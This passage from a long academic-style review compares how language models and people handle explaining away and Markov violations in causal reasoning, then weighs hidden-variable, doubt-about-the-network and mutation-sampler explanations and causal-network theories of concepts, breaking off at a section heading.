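Three papers compare how large language models and the 48 story readers answered Rehder and Waldmann's questions about a common effect. Each prompt contained the story and one question, and the model had to reply with a number from 0 to 100.

In February 2025, Dettki, Lake and colleagues tested four language models. GPT-4o explained away most strongly, followed by Claude 3 Opus and then people. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro did the opposite, rating one cause as more likely when the other was present. Under the Markov condition, the presence of one cause should not change the probability of the other when the effect is unknown. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro violated this condition more than people did, and Claude 3 Opus violated it least. GPT-4o treated each cause as making the other slightly less likely.

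*Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (December 2025) tested 30 combinations of model and settings, and 24 of them explained away more than people did. OpenAI's o3 explained away fully and did not violate the Markov condition. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had to answer at once, it did not explain away, and it violated the Markov condition. Eight of the 30 combinations violated the condition in that format.

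Asking models to reason step by step before answering usually helped the weaker ones, including Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. But it slightly reduced explaining away in GPT-4o and o3-mini, and increased Markov violations in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Dettki, Wu and Rehder tested more than 20 models in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (February 2026) and put the human gap at about 0.1. Most models had a larger gap, and most treated the causes as independent, though a minority showed Markov violations like those of people. To check that the models weren't relying on what they had read about economics or cities, the researchers replaced the variables' names with random strings. They also added irrelevant text to some questions, which weakened explaining away in many models and made Markov violations more common, though still less common than among people. Step-by-step reasoning largely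 restored explaining away. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave nearly the same pattern of answers in every version.

| Date | Explained away more than people | Showed Markov violations |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus | GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro (more than people), GPT-4o (slight, in the opposite direction) |
| December 2025 | 24 of 30 combinations | 8 of 30 when answering at once, including Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
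| February 2026 | Most of more than 20 models | A minority |

These results describe one generation of models, and developers have since released newer ones. They also don't show that the models were right and the people wrong, because the story doesn't determine a correct number. The fitted networks suggest that most models treated the stated causes as nearly sufficient and gave little weight to others. People gave more weight to causes that the story didn't mention, which is often sensible outside a laboratory and reduces the correct amount of explaining away.

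The conditions differed too. People answered with a slider that started at 50, which may have drawn their ratings towards the middle and shrunk the gap. People also never saw the padded or meaningless versions, so we don't know whether irrelevant text would affect them as much as it affected the weaker models.

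## Could people be reasoning correctly over a larger network?

A person who treats two effects of a known cause as related may think that something else also connects them, or she may doubt the experimenter's description. She could then be reasoning correctly over a network with more variables than the one the experimenter described, and her answer would violate the Markov condition only on the smaller network.

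### A virus with two strains

Suppose a virus that can cause a cough and a rash has two equally common strains. The strong strain produces each symptom with probability 0.9 and the weak strain with probability 0.6. Within each strain, the two symptoms are independent. A doctor knows that her patient has the virus but doesn't know which strain, so before examining him she puts the probability of a cough at 0.75.

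If she then finds a rash, the probability of the strong strain rises from 0.50 to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.60, and the probability of a cough becomes 0.60 × 0.9 + 0.40 × 0.6 = 0.78. If she finds no rash, the probability of the strong strain falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.20, and the probability of a cough falls to 0.66. The difference of 0.12 between the two cough probabilities is a Markov violation on a network with only the virus, the cough and the rash, but her reasoning is correct on the full network, which has a latent variable for the strain. If a laboratory identified the strain, she would learn nothing more about the cough from the rash.

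When a cause has the same hidden strength for both effects, the gap equals the variance of that strength divided by p(1 − p), where p is the average strength. Here the gap is 0.0225 / 0.1875 = 0.12. Fairly modest differences in strength can produce gaps as large as those in experiments. Suppose low interest rates produce each of their effects with probability 1 in half of all economies and 0.7 in the rest. When interest rates are low, the probability of a small trade deficit is then 0.88 if retirement savings are high and 0.70 if they are normal. The students in Rehder and Davis's study gave average ratings of 90 and 72.5 for these two cases.

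But the same students made an equally large error when interest rates were normal. The hidden strength of low interest rates can't matter in an economy without them, just as a virus's strength can't matter in a patient who doesn't have it. To explain both errors, we would need a second hidden variable, such as another cause that the two effects share.

### Mechanisms, agents and kinds of cause

The best evidence that people do add variables to the network comes from Park and Sloman's three experiments in *Mechanistic beliefs determine adherence to the Markov property in causal reasoning*. Park and Sloman varied whether the two links in a network worked through the same mechanism. Johnson and Ahn (2017), in *Causal Mechanisms*, describe one set of materials, in which smoking causes both lung impairment and either blood vessel damage or financial burden. People thought lung impairment more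 likely in a smoker who had damaged blood vessels, but learning that the smoker had a financial burden made no difference.

A larger network explains this. Smoking damages cells, and damaged cells harm both the lungs and the blood vessels, so cell damage screens off one from the other. Knowing that Lisa smokes doesn't settle how much cell damage she has, and her blood vessels are further evidence about it. If they are healthy, she may have some resistance to cell damage that also protects her lungs. Psychologists call such a factor a disabler, because it stops a cause from working. Money troubles are on a separate path, and are evidence about how much Lisa spends on cigarettes.

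People already know that lungs and blood vessels are related, so this example alone can't show that the mechanism matters. Marchant, Quillien and Chaigneau (2023), in *Uncertainty can explain apparent mistakes in causal reasoning*, describe a machine in which one line connected component A to B and another connected B to C. Violations were larger when the lines had the same colour than when they had different colours. Nobody has prior beliefs about coloured lines in an invented machine, so this example avoids the problem. Park and Sloman found more violations with a shared mechanism across the three experiments, which used common causes and chains, descriptions and observed cases, and asked for between 2 and 24 predictions.

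Who or what seems to be acting may also matter. Mayrhofer and Waldmann (2015), in *Agents and causes*, proposed that people blame a failed causal link on whichever party they see as the active one. In one version of their scenario, an alien sends its thoughts to several others, and in another, the others read its mind. The causal arrows are the same in both versions, but a sender with a faulty transmitter fails to reach everyone, while a poor mind reader affects only itself.

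Some invented figures show how much this changes. Suppose each of two receivers gets the thought with probability 0.81. If all the failures are the receivers' own, one receiver's success doesn't change the probability of the other's. If instead the sender fails 10% of the time, and each receiver independently misses 10% of the thoughts sent, the second receiver gets the thought with probability 0.90 when the first does and 0.43 when the first doesn't. Mayrhofer and Waldmann added separate sources of error for causes and effects to a causal Bayes network. As their model predicted, the size of the Markov violations depended on whether the causes or the effects were the agents.

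In *Structured correlation from the causal background*, Mayrhofer, Goodman and colleagues (2008) suggested more generally that people use abstract background knowledge about categories of causal relations to decide which links are likely to fail together. They represented this knowledge with a hierarchical Bayesian model, as Lucas and colleagues did for children's beliefs about "and" and "or" machines. A person with such knowledge could form sensible expectations about an unfamiliar system without knowing what the hidden variable is.

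### Doubting the experimenter

People may also doubt the network itself. An experimenter may be mistaken or lying, or may have described a relation that holds in some cases only. Wings let most birds fly, but they don't help an ostrich. Marchant and colleagues point out that a person with such doubts should not always follow the Markov condition, even if every network she considers does. In the chain X → Y → Z, her answer is

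P(Z | X, Y) = Σ P(Z | Y, H) × P(H | X, Y)

where the sum runs over the hypotheses H that she considers. X is irrelevant to Z within each hypothesis, but it changes how probable each hypothesis is.

A very simple version of this idea has been tested, with only two hypotheses. Either the experimenter's network is right, or there are no causal relations at all and each variable is present half the time. The only free parameter, the probability that the experimenter is right, was fitted to data that Kolvoort and colleagues had collected for *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure*. In that study, 43 people saw a diagram and 32 cases for each of three networks, then answered 27 kinds of question about each network.

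The best value for the parameter was 0.59. With it, the typical error in predicting the average answers fell from 0.115 to 0.052, and the model fitted 40 of the 43 people's answers better than the standard one did. The error was almost the same when Marchant and colleagues fitted the parameter on two of the networks and predicted answers about the third. Unlike the stated network, the model also explains why people's answers are usually too close to 50%.

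In the common-cause network, the cause raised the probability of each effect from 0.25 to 0.75. A person who starts with 0.59 confidence in this network should lower it to 0.42 if she sees the cause without one of its effects, and raise it to 0.68 if she sees them together. She should then give the other effect a probability of 0.60 if the first effect was absent and 0.67 if it was present. Doubt about the network also predicts a gap when the cause is absent, which the hidden strain does not.

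However, the predicted gap is only 0.07, and no other level of confidence makes it noticeably larger. In Rottman and Hastie's Chicago experiment, where the correct answer was also 0.75, students gave 0.77 and 0.65 for a common cause, a gap of 0.12. The 0.77 is also higher than this explanation predicts, because a person who gives some weight to the possibility that nothing causes anything should answer below 0.75 even when the other effect is present.

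Rottman and Hastie's common-effect network had the same probabilities as Kolvoort's, so we can also apply the model to their results on explaining away. The table gives the probability of one cause when the effect is high.

| The other cause | Stated network | With 0.59 confidence | Chicago students |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Unknown | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Low | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

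The model does very well in the last two rows, although nobody fitted it to these students. It fails in the first row, where a second cause should have lowered the students' estimate but raised it. Kolvoort's participants made the same mistake, as Marchant and colleagues acknowledge.

They also accept that 0.59 is surprisingly low, since it means that people who have read a description, studied a diagram and watched 32 cases still think there is a 41% chance that the variables are unrelated. Some participants were probably inattentive or answered at random, which would lower the fitted value without reflecting rational doubt. A richer set of hypotheses could produce larger gaps, for example if people think the links in a system are either all strong or all weak.

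### Errors that extra variables don't explain

Experimenters have controlled for much of the everyday knowledge that could connect the variables. Kolvoort and colleagues, like Rehder, varied which values went together, so errors from ordinary beliefs about interest rates should largely cancel out in the averages. This control does not rule out ideas that apply to any story, including shared mechanisms, active causes and doubts about the experimenter.

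When low interest rates cause small trade deficits but prevent high savings, students treat high savings as evidence against a small deficit. A hidden variable can explain this if it sets how strongly interest rates influence both effects, because high savings then suggest that low rates have little influence in this economy. But this isn't strong evidence that people reason correctly over a larger network. *A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning* reports that the mutation sampler, a theory in which people calculate imperfectly on the stated network, also predicted where the error would change sign.

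Rehder's results with a five-variable network about interest rates are harder to explain. Students who knew the values of all three variables between taxes and job mobility still treated one as evidence about the other. The hidden strength of low interest rates can't explain this, because the students already knew whether low rates had produced their usual effects. The hidden variable would have to influence the later links as well.

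Students also treated two causes of one effect as positively related when they knew nothing about the effect. Marchant and colleagues' model predicts no relation, because each cause has a probability of 0.5 whether or not the experimenter's network is right. A hidden variable that influences both causes would produce the relation, but sometimes it is hard to think of a plausible one. *Discounting and Augmentation in Causal Conditional Reasoning* considers this problem for causes that people treat as negatively related. Rain and a running sprinkler might be negatively related because nobody waters a lawn in the rain. A car breakdown and sleeping in would each make a person late for work, but there is no similar reason why someone whose car breaks down should be less likely to have slept in.

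No network of any size can reproduce the Chicago students' three averages in the table above, unless those averages combine the answers of people with different beliefs.

The defence is also weaker for people who have seen cases. If there were a hidden strain, coughs and rashes would tend to occur together among a doctor's infected patients. Participants in the microbe study saw almost no such pattern, yet their answers still showed a gap of 0.23. Someone who initially expected a hidden connection should have moved further towards the data.

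### Room to fit anything

If we may add variables freely, only incoherent answers can count against the claim that people reason correctly over some network, as with the weakest reading in section 1. One latent variable with enough values can reproduce any coherent set of probabilities. For three true-or-false variables, eight values are enough, each fixing one combination of the three. In the strain example, we can similarly produce any gap between 0 and 1 by choosing how strong the strains are and how common each is.

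In their experiments, Park and Sloman changed the mechanism and predicted that the violations would change with it. This is persuasive because they didn't choose a hidden variable to fit answers they had already collected. Telling participants the value of the supposed hidden variable would be an even more direct test, because the gap should then disappear, as it does for a doctor who knows the strain.

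Psychologists have had the same argument about Bayesian models of the mind in general, in which people update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Jones and Love (2011), in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?*, objected to explaining behaviour from rational principles without considering the psychological processes that produce it. They compared this approach to behaviourism, which also set such processes aside. They worried that models built this way have too few constraints, because researchers seldom measure either the mental processes or the environment to which people are supposedly adapted.

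Chater, Goodman and colleagues, in *The imaginary fundamentalists*, replied that nobody holds the view under attack. They said Bayesian researchers study algorithms and representations, attend to the structure of the environment, and compare rival models. Gopnik, in *Probabilistic models as theories of children's minds*, answered that her programme does make a psychological claim, that children have representations and learning mechanisms we can characterise as causal models. This defends the storage reading and gives critics something to test beyond whether the models fit the data well.

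Later critics questioned particular modelling choices and the selection of tasks. Griffiths and Tenenbaum had asked people to guess the length of a poem from the line number of a friend's favourite line. Their model fitted the answers well, but it assumed that a favourite line is equally likely to come from anywhere in the poem. The critics found a collection of favourite passages in which most were first or last lines, and a model that took this into account made quite different predictions. They also complained that researchers selectively report tasks on which people do well. People are about as accurate as a Newtonian model with some visual error at judging whether a tower of blocks will fall, but many misjudge a balance beam, which involves the same physics.

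In *Relevant and Robust*, Goodman, Frank and colleagues (2015) defended the models. The critics still maintained that Bayesian theory offers no principled way to choose among the many models that might apply to a task. Their complaint is fair when someone proposes a hidden variable only after seeing a Markov violation. It is much weaker against the studies with coloured lines or aliens, where the experimenters varied the feature that was supposed to matter.

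### Must real causes obey the Markov condition?

Philosophers disagree about whether the Markov condition is true of causes in the world. In *Causal Diversity and the Markov Condition*, Nancy Cartwright (1999) describes a factory whose process produces a chemical with probability 0.8. Whenever it produces the chemical, it also produces a pollutant, and otherwise it produces neither. The process causes both, and neither causes the other. Yet someone who knows that the process is running can tell from the chemical whether there is any pollutant. She argues that a cause that works only some of the time needn't produce its effects independently.

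In *Independence, Invariance and the Causal Markov Condition* (1999), Daniel Hausman and James Woodward defend the condition by linking it to intervention. Suppose neither of two variables causes the other, yet they remain related after we fix all their direct causes. Whatever still makes the first vary acts much like an intervention on it, and the second changes too. But if changing the first from outside changes the second, then the first causes the second, which contradicts the assumption. On this view, the factory story probably leaves something out, such as an intermediate step in the reaction that yields both products.

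Cartwright rejects treating chance variation as an intervention. If the process is truly random, nothing outside it makes the chemical appear on one occasion and not another, so its appearance is unlike a change that somebody imposes. The main disagreement is therefore whether leftover randomness in an effect belongs to that effect alone. Hausman and Woodward think it does, at least outside quantum physics, while Cartwright thinks this depends on the particular cause.

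Both views partly justify violating the condition after reading a short causal story. If Hausman and Woodward are right, two effects are independent given their stated cause only when the network includes every other cause they share, and a few sentences about interest rates don't establish that it does. If Cartwright is right, even a complete list of causes might not be enough. Neither view justifies the Chicago students' violations as well, because those students had watched 32 cases in which the effects were independent once the cause was known.

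## Could people have the right network and compute with it badly?

Hidden variables explain some of the errors people make about causal networks, but not all of them. People may also hold the network they were taught but be unable to calculate with it exactly. Davis and Rehder proposed in *A Process Model of Causal Reasoning* (2020) that people imagine a few concrete cases, one after another, and answer from a tally of them. They named their model the mutation sampler because each new case differs from the last in the value of at most one variable.

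### Imagining a few economies

Suppose half of all economies have low interest rates. A small trade deficit and high retirement savings each occur in 75% of economies with low rates and 25% of the others. Someone hears that an economy has low interest rates and high savings, and has to judge how likely a small deficit is. According to the mutation sampler, she does the following:

1. She starts with a typical economy, which has either all three features or none of them.
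2. She picks one feature at random and imagines the same economy with that feature changed.
3. If the changed economy is at least as probable as the current one, she moves to it. If it is less probable, she moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the two. If she doesn't move, she counts the current economy again.
4. After a few rounds she stops and looks at the economies in her tally that had low rates and high savings. Her answer is the share of these with a small deficit.

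An economy with all three features has a probability of 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.281. Without the small deficit, the probability is 0.094, a third as much, so if she picks the deficit, she makes the change one time in three. The same is true of savings. An economy with both effects but without low interest rates has a probability of 0.031, so if she picks interest rates, she makes the change one time in nine. Since she picks each feature a third of the time, her second economy lacks the small deficit with probability 1/9, high savings with probability 1/9, and low rates with probability 1/27, and is otherwise the same as the first. If she starts from an economy with none of the features, she adds each one with the same probability that she removes it here.

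Now suppose 54 people each count two economies, the starting one and one more, and half of them start at each typical state. On average, their combined tally of economies with low interest rates is:

| | High savings | Normal savings |
|---|---|---|
| Small deficit | 47 | 3 |
| Normal deficit | 3 | 1 |

The probability of a small deficit is therefore 47/50 = 0.94 when savings are high and 3/4 = 0.75 when they are normal, but it should be 0.75 in both cases. The four numbers should be in the proportions 9, 3, 3 and 1, so the error comes entirely from counting too many economies like the one where half the people started.

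The error shrinks as people imagine more economies:

| Economies counted | Answer if savings are high | Answer if savings are normal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| 12 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 32 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

The rule in step 3 is the Metropolis-Hastings rule, a standard method for approximating a distribution by random sampling. With enough samples, it gives the right answer from any starting point. Davis and Rehder think people start at typical states because these are easy to find. In these states, no cause is present without its effect, so a person can pick them out without considering the strength or direction of the links. Typical states also tend to be probable, so starting there biases a short run but usually makes it more accurate overall.

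The procedure also requires little computation. A person can compare two states that differ in one variable using only the probabilities attached to that variable and its direct effects, which a causal network already contains. In one five-variable network with 32 possible states, a run of 12 samples visits about five different states on average.

### How well the model fits

Davis and Rehder compared their sampling model with exact calculation on data from published experiments. The sampling model fitted judgments of conditional probability better in all 19 conditions, which covered 690 people and eight networks. It also fitted better in 21 of 25 conditions in which 1,044 people judged whether an item belonged to a category. These comparisons penalised the sampling model for its extra parameters, which were the average number of samples and, for the category judgments, how often people start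 from each typical state.

Brief sampling also accounts for an error in an experiment by Waldmann and Hagmayer, in which students reasoned about substances in chimpanzees. In the common-cause version, a third substance caused both sonin and xanthan, so injections that changed sonin should not have affected xanthan. But students expected more xanthan after an injection that raised sonin than after one that lowered it. If people correctly cut the arrow into sonin but then sample only briefly from typical states, the two substances still seem related.

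Davis and Rehder removed the model's assumptions one at a time to see which mattered. For conditional probabilities, the starting point mattered most. A version that started at typical states but could jump to any other state fitted nearly as well as the full model, while one that changed a single variable at a time but started anywhere fitted much worse. For judgments about categories, the rule of changing one variable at a time mattered more.

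Good fits to old data are limited evidence for the model, because Rehder knew about Markov violations before he and Davis designed it. Its predictions about experiments nobody had yet run are a harder test.

### Preventive causes

Suppose that low interest rates cause small deficits but prevent high savings, so that high savings occur in 25% of economies with low rates and 75% of the others. A typical economy then has low rates, a small deficit and normal savings, or the opposite of all three. After two samples, the probability of a small deficit is 0.94 if savings are normal and 0.75 if they are high. The worked example gave the same two answers the other way round, so the Markov violation reverses.

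In 2020, Davis and Rehder published a prediction of this kind for a chain. The next year, Rehder and Davis found the reversal for a common cause in the interest-rate experiment described earlier. When low rates prevented both effects, the error returned to its usual direction, as the model predicts, though it was smaller. In *Extending a Rational Process Model of Causal Reasoning* (2024), Rehder reported three further experiments, on a common cause, a chain and a common effect. The violations reversed in every network that mixed the two kinds of link.

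Some networks have no typical state. In the four-variable experiment in *A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning*, some students read that low interest rates cause both small deficits and high savings, but that small deficits encourage job mobility while high savings prevent it. No combination of values agrees with all four links. Davis and Rehder had suggested that people would then start from any state, which should make the Markov violations disappear. Among 112 students, the average gap was 9.6 points when all four links were positive and 2.5 points when one was preventive. The smaller gap was not statistically distinguishable from zero, but this is only modest evidence that it was zero, because only about 28 students saw each version with a preventive link.

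This result is hard to explain in other ways. The students judged the deficit from interest rates and savings, and the preventive link lay further on, between one of these effects and job mobility. If they had believed that low interest rates have a hidden strength that varies between economies, the gap should have been the same in both groups.

This is good evidence that typical states cause the error, but not that people sample. In the groups with a preventive link, exact calculation fitted slightly better than the sampler. That is unsurprising, because a sampler without a favoured starting point only approximates exact calculation and has an extra parameter.

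### Rival models with the same averages

Rehder's dual-prototype model also gives the two typical states too much weight, but without sampling. In the worked example, average answers could not distinguish it from the sampling model. The correct proportions among economies with low rates are 9, 3, 3 and 1, and two samples give 47, 3, 3 and 1. Multiplying the correct weights of the typical states by 47/9, or about 5.2, produces the same proportions as two samples, and therefore the same answer to every question about this network. Eight samples correspond to a multiplier of about 1.5.

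In other networks, the match is close but not always exact. Davis and Rehder report that runs of two to seven samples give virtually the same judgments as beta-Q, a later version of the dual-prototype model. They also tried Gibbs sampling, in which a person picks one variable and draws a new value for it given all the others. It fitted people's judgments about as well but needed more samples. They prefer a sampling model to beta-Q because it explains why typical states would seem too probable. Their reason is sound, but people's average answers don't support the sampling model over beta-Q.

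Rehder found that errors are as large across three known variables as across one. Both models fit this finding, but it counts against the leaky-gate model, in which each known variable blocks information only partly.

In quantum probability models, the order of the facts also matters. These models borrow the mathematics of quantum mechanics, in which taking account of one fact can change the effect of the next. Trueblood and colleagues (2017) found that people making causal judgments gave more weight to what they had learned most recently. The mutation sampler's tally doesn't depend on the order in which someone reads the facts, so the model would need an addition to explain this finding.

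Davis and Rehder object that researchers had applied quantum models to only one causal network, a common effect with three variables. The theory also has no rule for deriving its settings from the arrows or the strength of the links, so it doesn't predict in advance that people will treat a common cause differently from a common effect. This criticism comes from rivals, but the gap is real, because people do treat the two differently. Huang and colleagues (2024) have since proposed a "quantum sequential sampler", meant to connect subjective probability with the judgments people report.

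### Why one person gives different answers

If people reason by sampling, the same person should give different answers to the same question on different occasions. Testing for this variation could help distinguish the sampling model from models that only adjust the probabilities.

Davis and Rehder claim that each judgment comes from a single short run of samples, but they calculated most of their predictions from the expected tally, which is like pooling the samples of many people. After two samples, half of the people in the worked example have imagined no economy with low rates and high savings, and 93% have imagined none with low rates and normal savings. The model assumes that people who have imagined no relevant economy answer 0.5. The average answer across everyone is therefore 0.72 when savings are high and 0.52 when they are normal, instead of the 0.94 and 0.75 given by the expected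 tally. These averages are closer to the pattern in Rottman and Hastie's Chicago experiment, where most of the error was in the second answer.

But single runs also produce many extreme answers. Kolvoort, Temme and van Maanen simulated 10,000 runs of 12 samples each on a network with the same probabilities as the worked example (*The Bayesian Mutation Sampler Explains Distributions of Causal Judgments*, 2023). Each run estimated the probability of one effect when the cause was present and the other effect absent. In 39% of runs the answer was 50% because neither of the relevant states had come up. In another 33% it was 100%, and in 9% it was 0%, because only one of them had. People rarely answer 0% or 100%, and most of their answers lie between 50% and the correct value.

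Kolvoort and colleagues therefore added an idea from the Bayesian sampler of Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020). In that model, people don't report the bare proportion in their samples but combine it with a prior expectation about what answers are likely. If N₁ of the relevant samples have the effect and N₀ don't, the answer is

(N₁ + β) / (N₁ + N₀ + 2β)

where β measures how strongly the person expects answers near the middle. With β = 1, someone with a single relevant sample, which has the effect, answers 67% instead of 100%.

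Kolvoort and colleagues fitted this "Bayesian mutation sampler" to the answers of the 43 people whose data Marchant and colleagues had used to test doubts about the experimenter. Its typical error in predicting average answers was 2.7 percentage points, compared with 7.5 for the original sampler and 5.2 for Marchant's model. But Kolvoort and colleagues fitted two parameters for each combination of person, network and time limit, 387 pairs in all, while Marchant's model used one number for everybody.

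The fitted values also change the explanation, because most of the Markov violation would now come from the prior. The median number of samples was about 45, while earlier fits of the original model to causal reasoning had averaged about 13. After 45 samples, the starting point hardly matters. With the median β of 1.45, the expected tally in the worked example gives answers of about 0.72 and 0.66, a gap of 0.06, and a gap of 0.05 would remain if people could start anywhere. Low interest rates seldom occur with normal savings, so a person has few such samples, and the prior pulls that answer further towards 50%.

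This is hard to reconcile with Rehder's result on preventive links. A preventive link between savings and job mobility doesn't change how often low interest rates occur with normal savings, so the pull towards 50% should have produced a similar gap in both groups, but the gap nearly disappeared when the link was preventive. Kolvoort's participants had seen cases, while Rehder's had only read descriptions, so the error may have different causes in the two situations.

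Kolvoort, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Models of Variability in Probabilistic Causal Judgments*, measured the variation within each person directly. They asked equivalent questions about five topics, swapped the two effects of a common cause, and sometimes asked for the probability that a variable was absent, to keep people from remembering their earlier answers. Each of 29 people answered each of six kinds of question about 20 times. Two answers by the same person to the same kind of question differed by 11 to 14 points on average, depending on how much information the question gave and whether that information was consistent. Carelessness in moving the slider would, by itself, produce about the same variation for every question.

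They then compared the Bayesian mutation sampler with four other explanations, each of which could be combined with guessing:

| Explanation of the variation | People it fitted best |
|---|---|
| Bayesian mutation sampler | 59% |
| Correct reasoning with noise in the response | 28% |
| Uncertainty about base rates and causal strengths | 7% |
| Drawing an answer from a distribution centred on the correct value, more spread out when relevant cases are rare | 3% |
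| Misreading the question | 0% |

The five models predicted average answers about equally well, with typical errors of 5 or 6 points, so only the spread of the answers could clearly distinguish them. The results favour sampling for most people, though a sizeable minority seem to reason correctly but respond imprecisely. For the group as a whole, every model did best with a separate guessing rate for each of the six kinds of question, so sampling alone doesn't explain the pattern.

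### Does more time help?

The mutation sampler predicts that time pressure will make Markov violations larger, because a person in a hurry has time for fewer samples. The experiments don't show this, and the earliest found nearly the opposite.

In *Human Deviations from Normative Causal Reasoning*, Rehder (2006) asked people to compare two economies in which high interest rates cause small trade deficits and low savings. Both economies had high interest rates, and one was also known to have a small deficit. People had to say which was more likely to have low savings, or that the two were equally likely. The correct answer was "equally likely", but people tended to choose the economy with the small deficit. In a second experiment, Rehder recorded people as they justified their choices, and the errors became slightly more common. In a third, he removed the "equally likely" option and compared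 people who justified their choices with people who had to answer within 14 seconds. The people who justified their choices made more errors.

Rehder suggested that they had more time to think of additional connections, such as a way for small deficits to affect savings. That would support the view that people reason over a larger network. But his one-page report doesn't give the number of participants, and asking people for a justification gives them more time but also encourages them to find a reason for choosing one economy over the other.

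Later studies found that deadlines had no effect. In Rehder's 2014 experiments, a deadline did not change Markov violations. Kolvoort, Schulz and colleagues, in *Testing theories of causal reasoning using response times and deadlines*, gave people 6, 9 or 20 seconds to answer questions about three-variable networks. Neither the deadline nor the time people took affected Markov violations or explaining away. When Kolvoort and colleagues fitted the Bayesian mutation sampler to answers given under different deadlines, the median number of samples rose from 40 at the shortest deadline to 50 at the longest, but the statistical evidence favoured no effect of the deadline by about four to one.

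These deadlines may have been too long to test the model. In the data that Kolvoort and colleagues fitted, people took an average of four to five seconds on two common kinds of question, so a six-second limit would rarely have interrupted them. A deadline of one or two seconds might have an effect, if people could still read the question in that time.

Differences between people give the model a little support. People whose fitted runs were longer also took longer to answer, with a correlation of 0.34. Their answers were also much more accurate, but this is nearly guaranteed, because Kolvoort and colleagues estimated run length from the same answers. Davis and Rehder also cite Trueblood's finding that people who scored lower on a test of reflective thinking made more Markov violations, which would make sense if they took fewer samples.

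### Separating the network from the procedure

We can't tell from average judgments alone whether the error is in a person's network or in how she uses it. Someone who answers 0.94 and 0.75 may have the correct network and take two samples. She may have a network with an extra arrow between savings and the deficit, and calculate perfectly. Or she may believe that typical economies are more common than they are. A similar ambiguity arises when we try to infer a person's preferences from her imperfect choices.

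Davis and Rehder tried to observe the samples more directly. They gave 120 students 50 pennies each to distribute over the eight possible states of a network, showing the mix of cases they would expect. Students who had learned a common effect put too many coins on the two typical states and made the two causes positively related. Students who had learned a common cause made its effects related even after the cause was taken into account, though for this group exact calculation still fitted better than the sampler after the penalty for the extra parameter. Davis and Rehder see the coins as evidence of sampling. But the students could see all eight states and didn't have to think of cases one at a time, so their beliefs might equally have been distorted before they did any sampling.

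Repeated answers are more informative. A person who calculates exactly on a distorted network should give the same answer every time, apart from noise. In the study of repeated judgments, most people's answers varied in a way that exact calculation plus noise doesn't explain well, so at least part of the error probably comes from how people calculate.

An experimenter could also try to change the procedure without changing the network. Davis and Rehder suggest prompting people to think of a particular case just before they answer a question. If people start sampling from that case, their answer should shift towards it, even though they have learned nothing new about the causes. Davis and Rehder also suggest that people who have seen data may start from a remembered case instead of a typical one, which could explain why Rehder and Waldmann's participants did better with data alone. Without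 such an experiment, the model is too flexible, because researchers can choose a starting point to fit the results, just as they can choose a hidden variable.

Evidence for a stored network would have to come from one person doing several tasks. A researcher could estimate causal strengths from that person's predictions, then use the same strengths to predict the person's diagnoses and judgments about interventions. Davis and Rehder fitted the strengths separately for each experiment they analysed, and the experiments on reasoning, categories and interventions involved different people. Their results therefore show that one procedure can describe several kinds of judgment, but not that one person uses the same network for all of them.

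## Can a causal network express what people understand by a concept?

In the experiments so far, people judged the probabilities of a few variables that an experimenter had chosen. Knowing what a bird is seems to involve more than that. But a causal network could still describe the concept if understanding birds consists largely of knowing how their features produce one another. This idea develops the theory-theory of concepts, which holds that people organise concepts within and around theories, and that using a concept involves reasoning about causes and explanations (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Theory-Theory of Concepts*).

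### Features that belong together

Rehder's *Causal Categorization with Bayes Nets* turned this idea into a theory with numerical predictions. In this theory, a concept is a small causal network of features, and an animal is a better member of a category the more likely the network is to produce its combination of features. In older prototype theories, an animal is a better member the more typical features it has. By that measure, a flightless bird that nests in trees is a better example of a bird than a flightless bird that nests on the ground, because it has one more typical feature. But if people think that birds nest in trees because they can fly, Rehder's theory predicts that they will find the tree-nesting bird stranger than the ground-nesting one, which could be an ostrich.

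To test the theory, Rehder taught 108 undergraduates at the University of Illinois about invented categories with four features each, including the shrimp described in section 4. A third of the students learned that one feature causes the other three. Another third learned that three features each cause the fourth, and the rest learned nothing about causes. The students then rated all 16 combinations of features, from 0 to 100, as members of the category.

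In the table, the central feature is the shared cause or the shared effect. The group in the last column had no central feature, so where one feature is missing, that column gives the average over all four.

| Features the animal has | One feature causes three | Three features cause one | No causes mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 90.8 | 91.0 | 75.6 |
| All but one of the outer features | 63.8 | 73.8 | 69.3 |
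| All but the central feature | 39.4 | 33.8 | 69.3 |
| None | 60.0 | 70.0 | 70.7 |

Students who had learned that one typical feature of an animal causes the other three gave a lower rating to an animal with only the three effects than to one with none of the four features. A causal network can explain this, but counting features can't. Rehder's network has a probability c that the cause is present, a probability m that it produces a given effect, and a probability b that something else does. The probability of an animal with all four features is then c × [1 − (1 − m)(1 − b)]³, and the probability of one with only the three effects is (1 − c) × b³. With the average values that Rehder fitted (c = 0.578, m = 0.214, b = 0.437), these come to 0.100 and 0.035. An animal with none of the features has a probability of 0.075, so the network ranks the three animals in the same order as the students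 did.

The network also predicts that one cause is nearly enough to explain a shared effect. When the effect was present, the first cause more than doubled the average rating, from 26 to 57. The second raised it by a further 30% and the third by 23%. A theory in which people only check whether each cause agrees with its effect would not predict that the first cause raises the rating most.

The fitted numbers give less support to the idea that people store one network and use it for every task. In the fitted model, the shared cause raises the probability of each effect only from 0.44 to 0.56. When Rehder and Burnett asked other people to predict a shrimp's missing features, the same kind of cause moved their ratings by about 60 points. The rating scale may explain part of this difference. Rehder assumed that membership ratings are proportional to probability, so if people avoid very low ratings,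 causal links will look weaker than they are. Still, networks of the same shape fit both tasks only if their causal strengths are very different.

The theory also assumes the features without explaining them. A network can contain an arrow from "flies" to "nests in trees", but a person needs the concepts of flying and nesting before she can use it.

### Every parent has a parent

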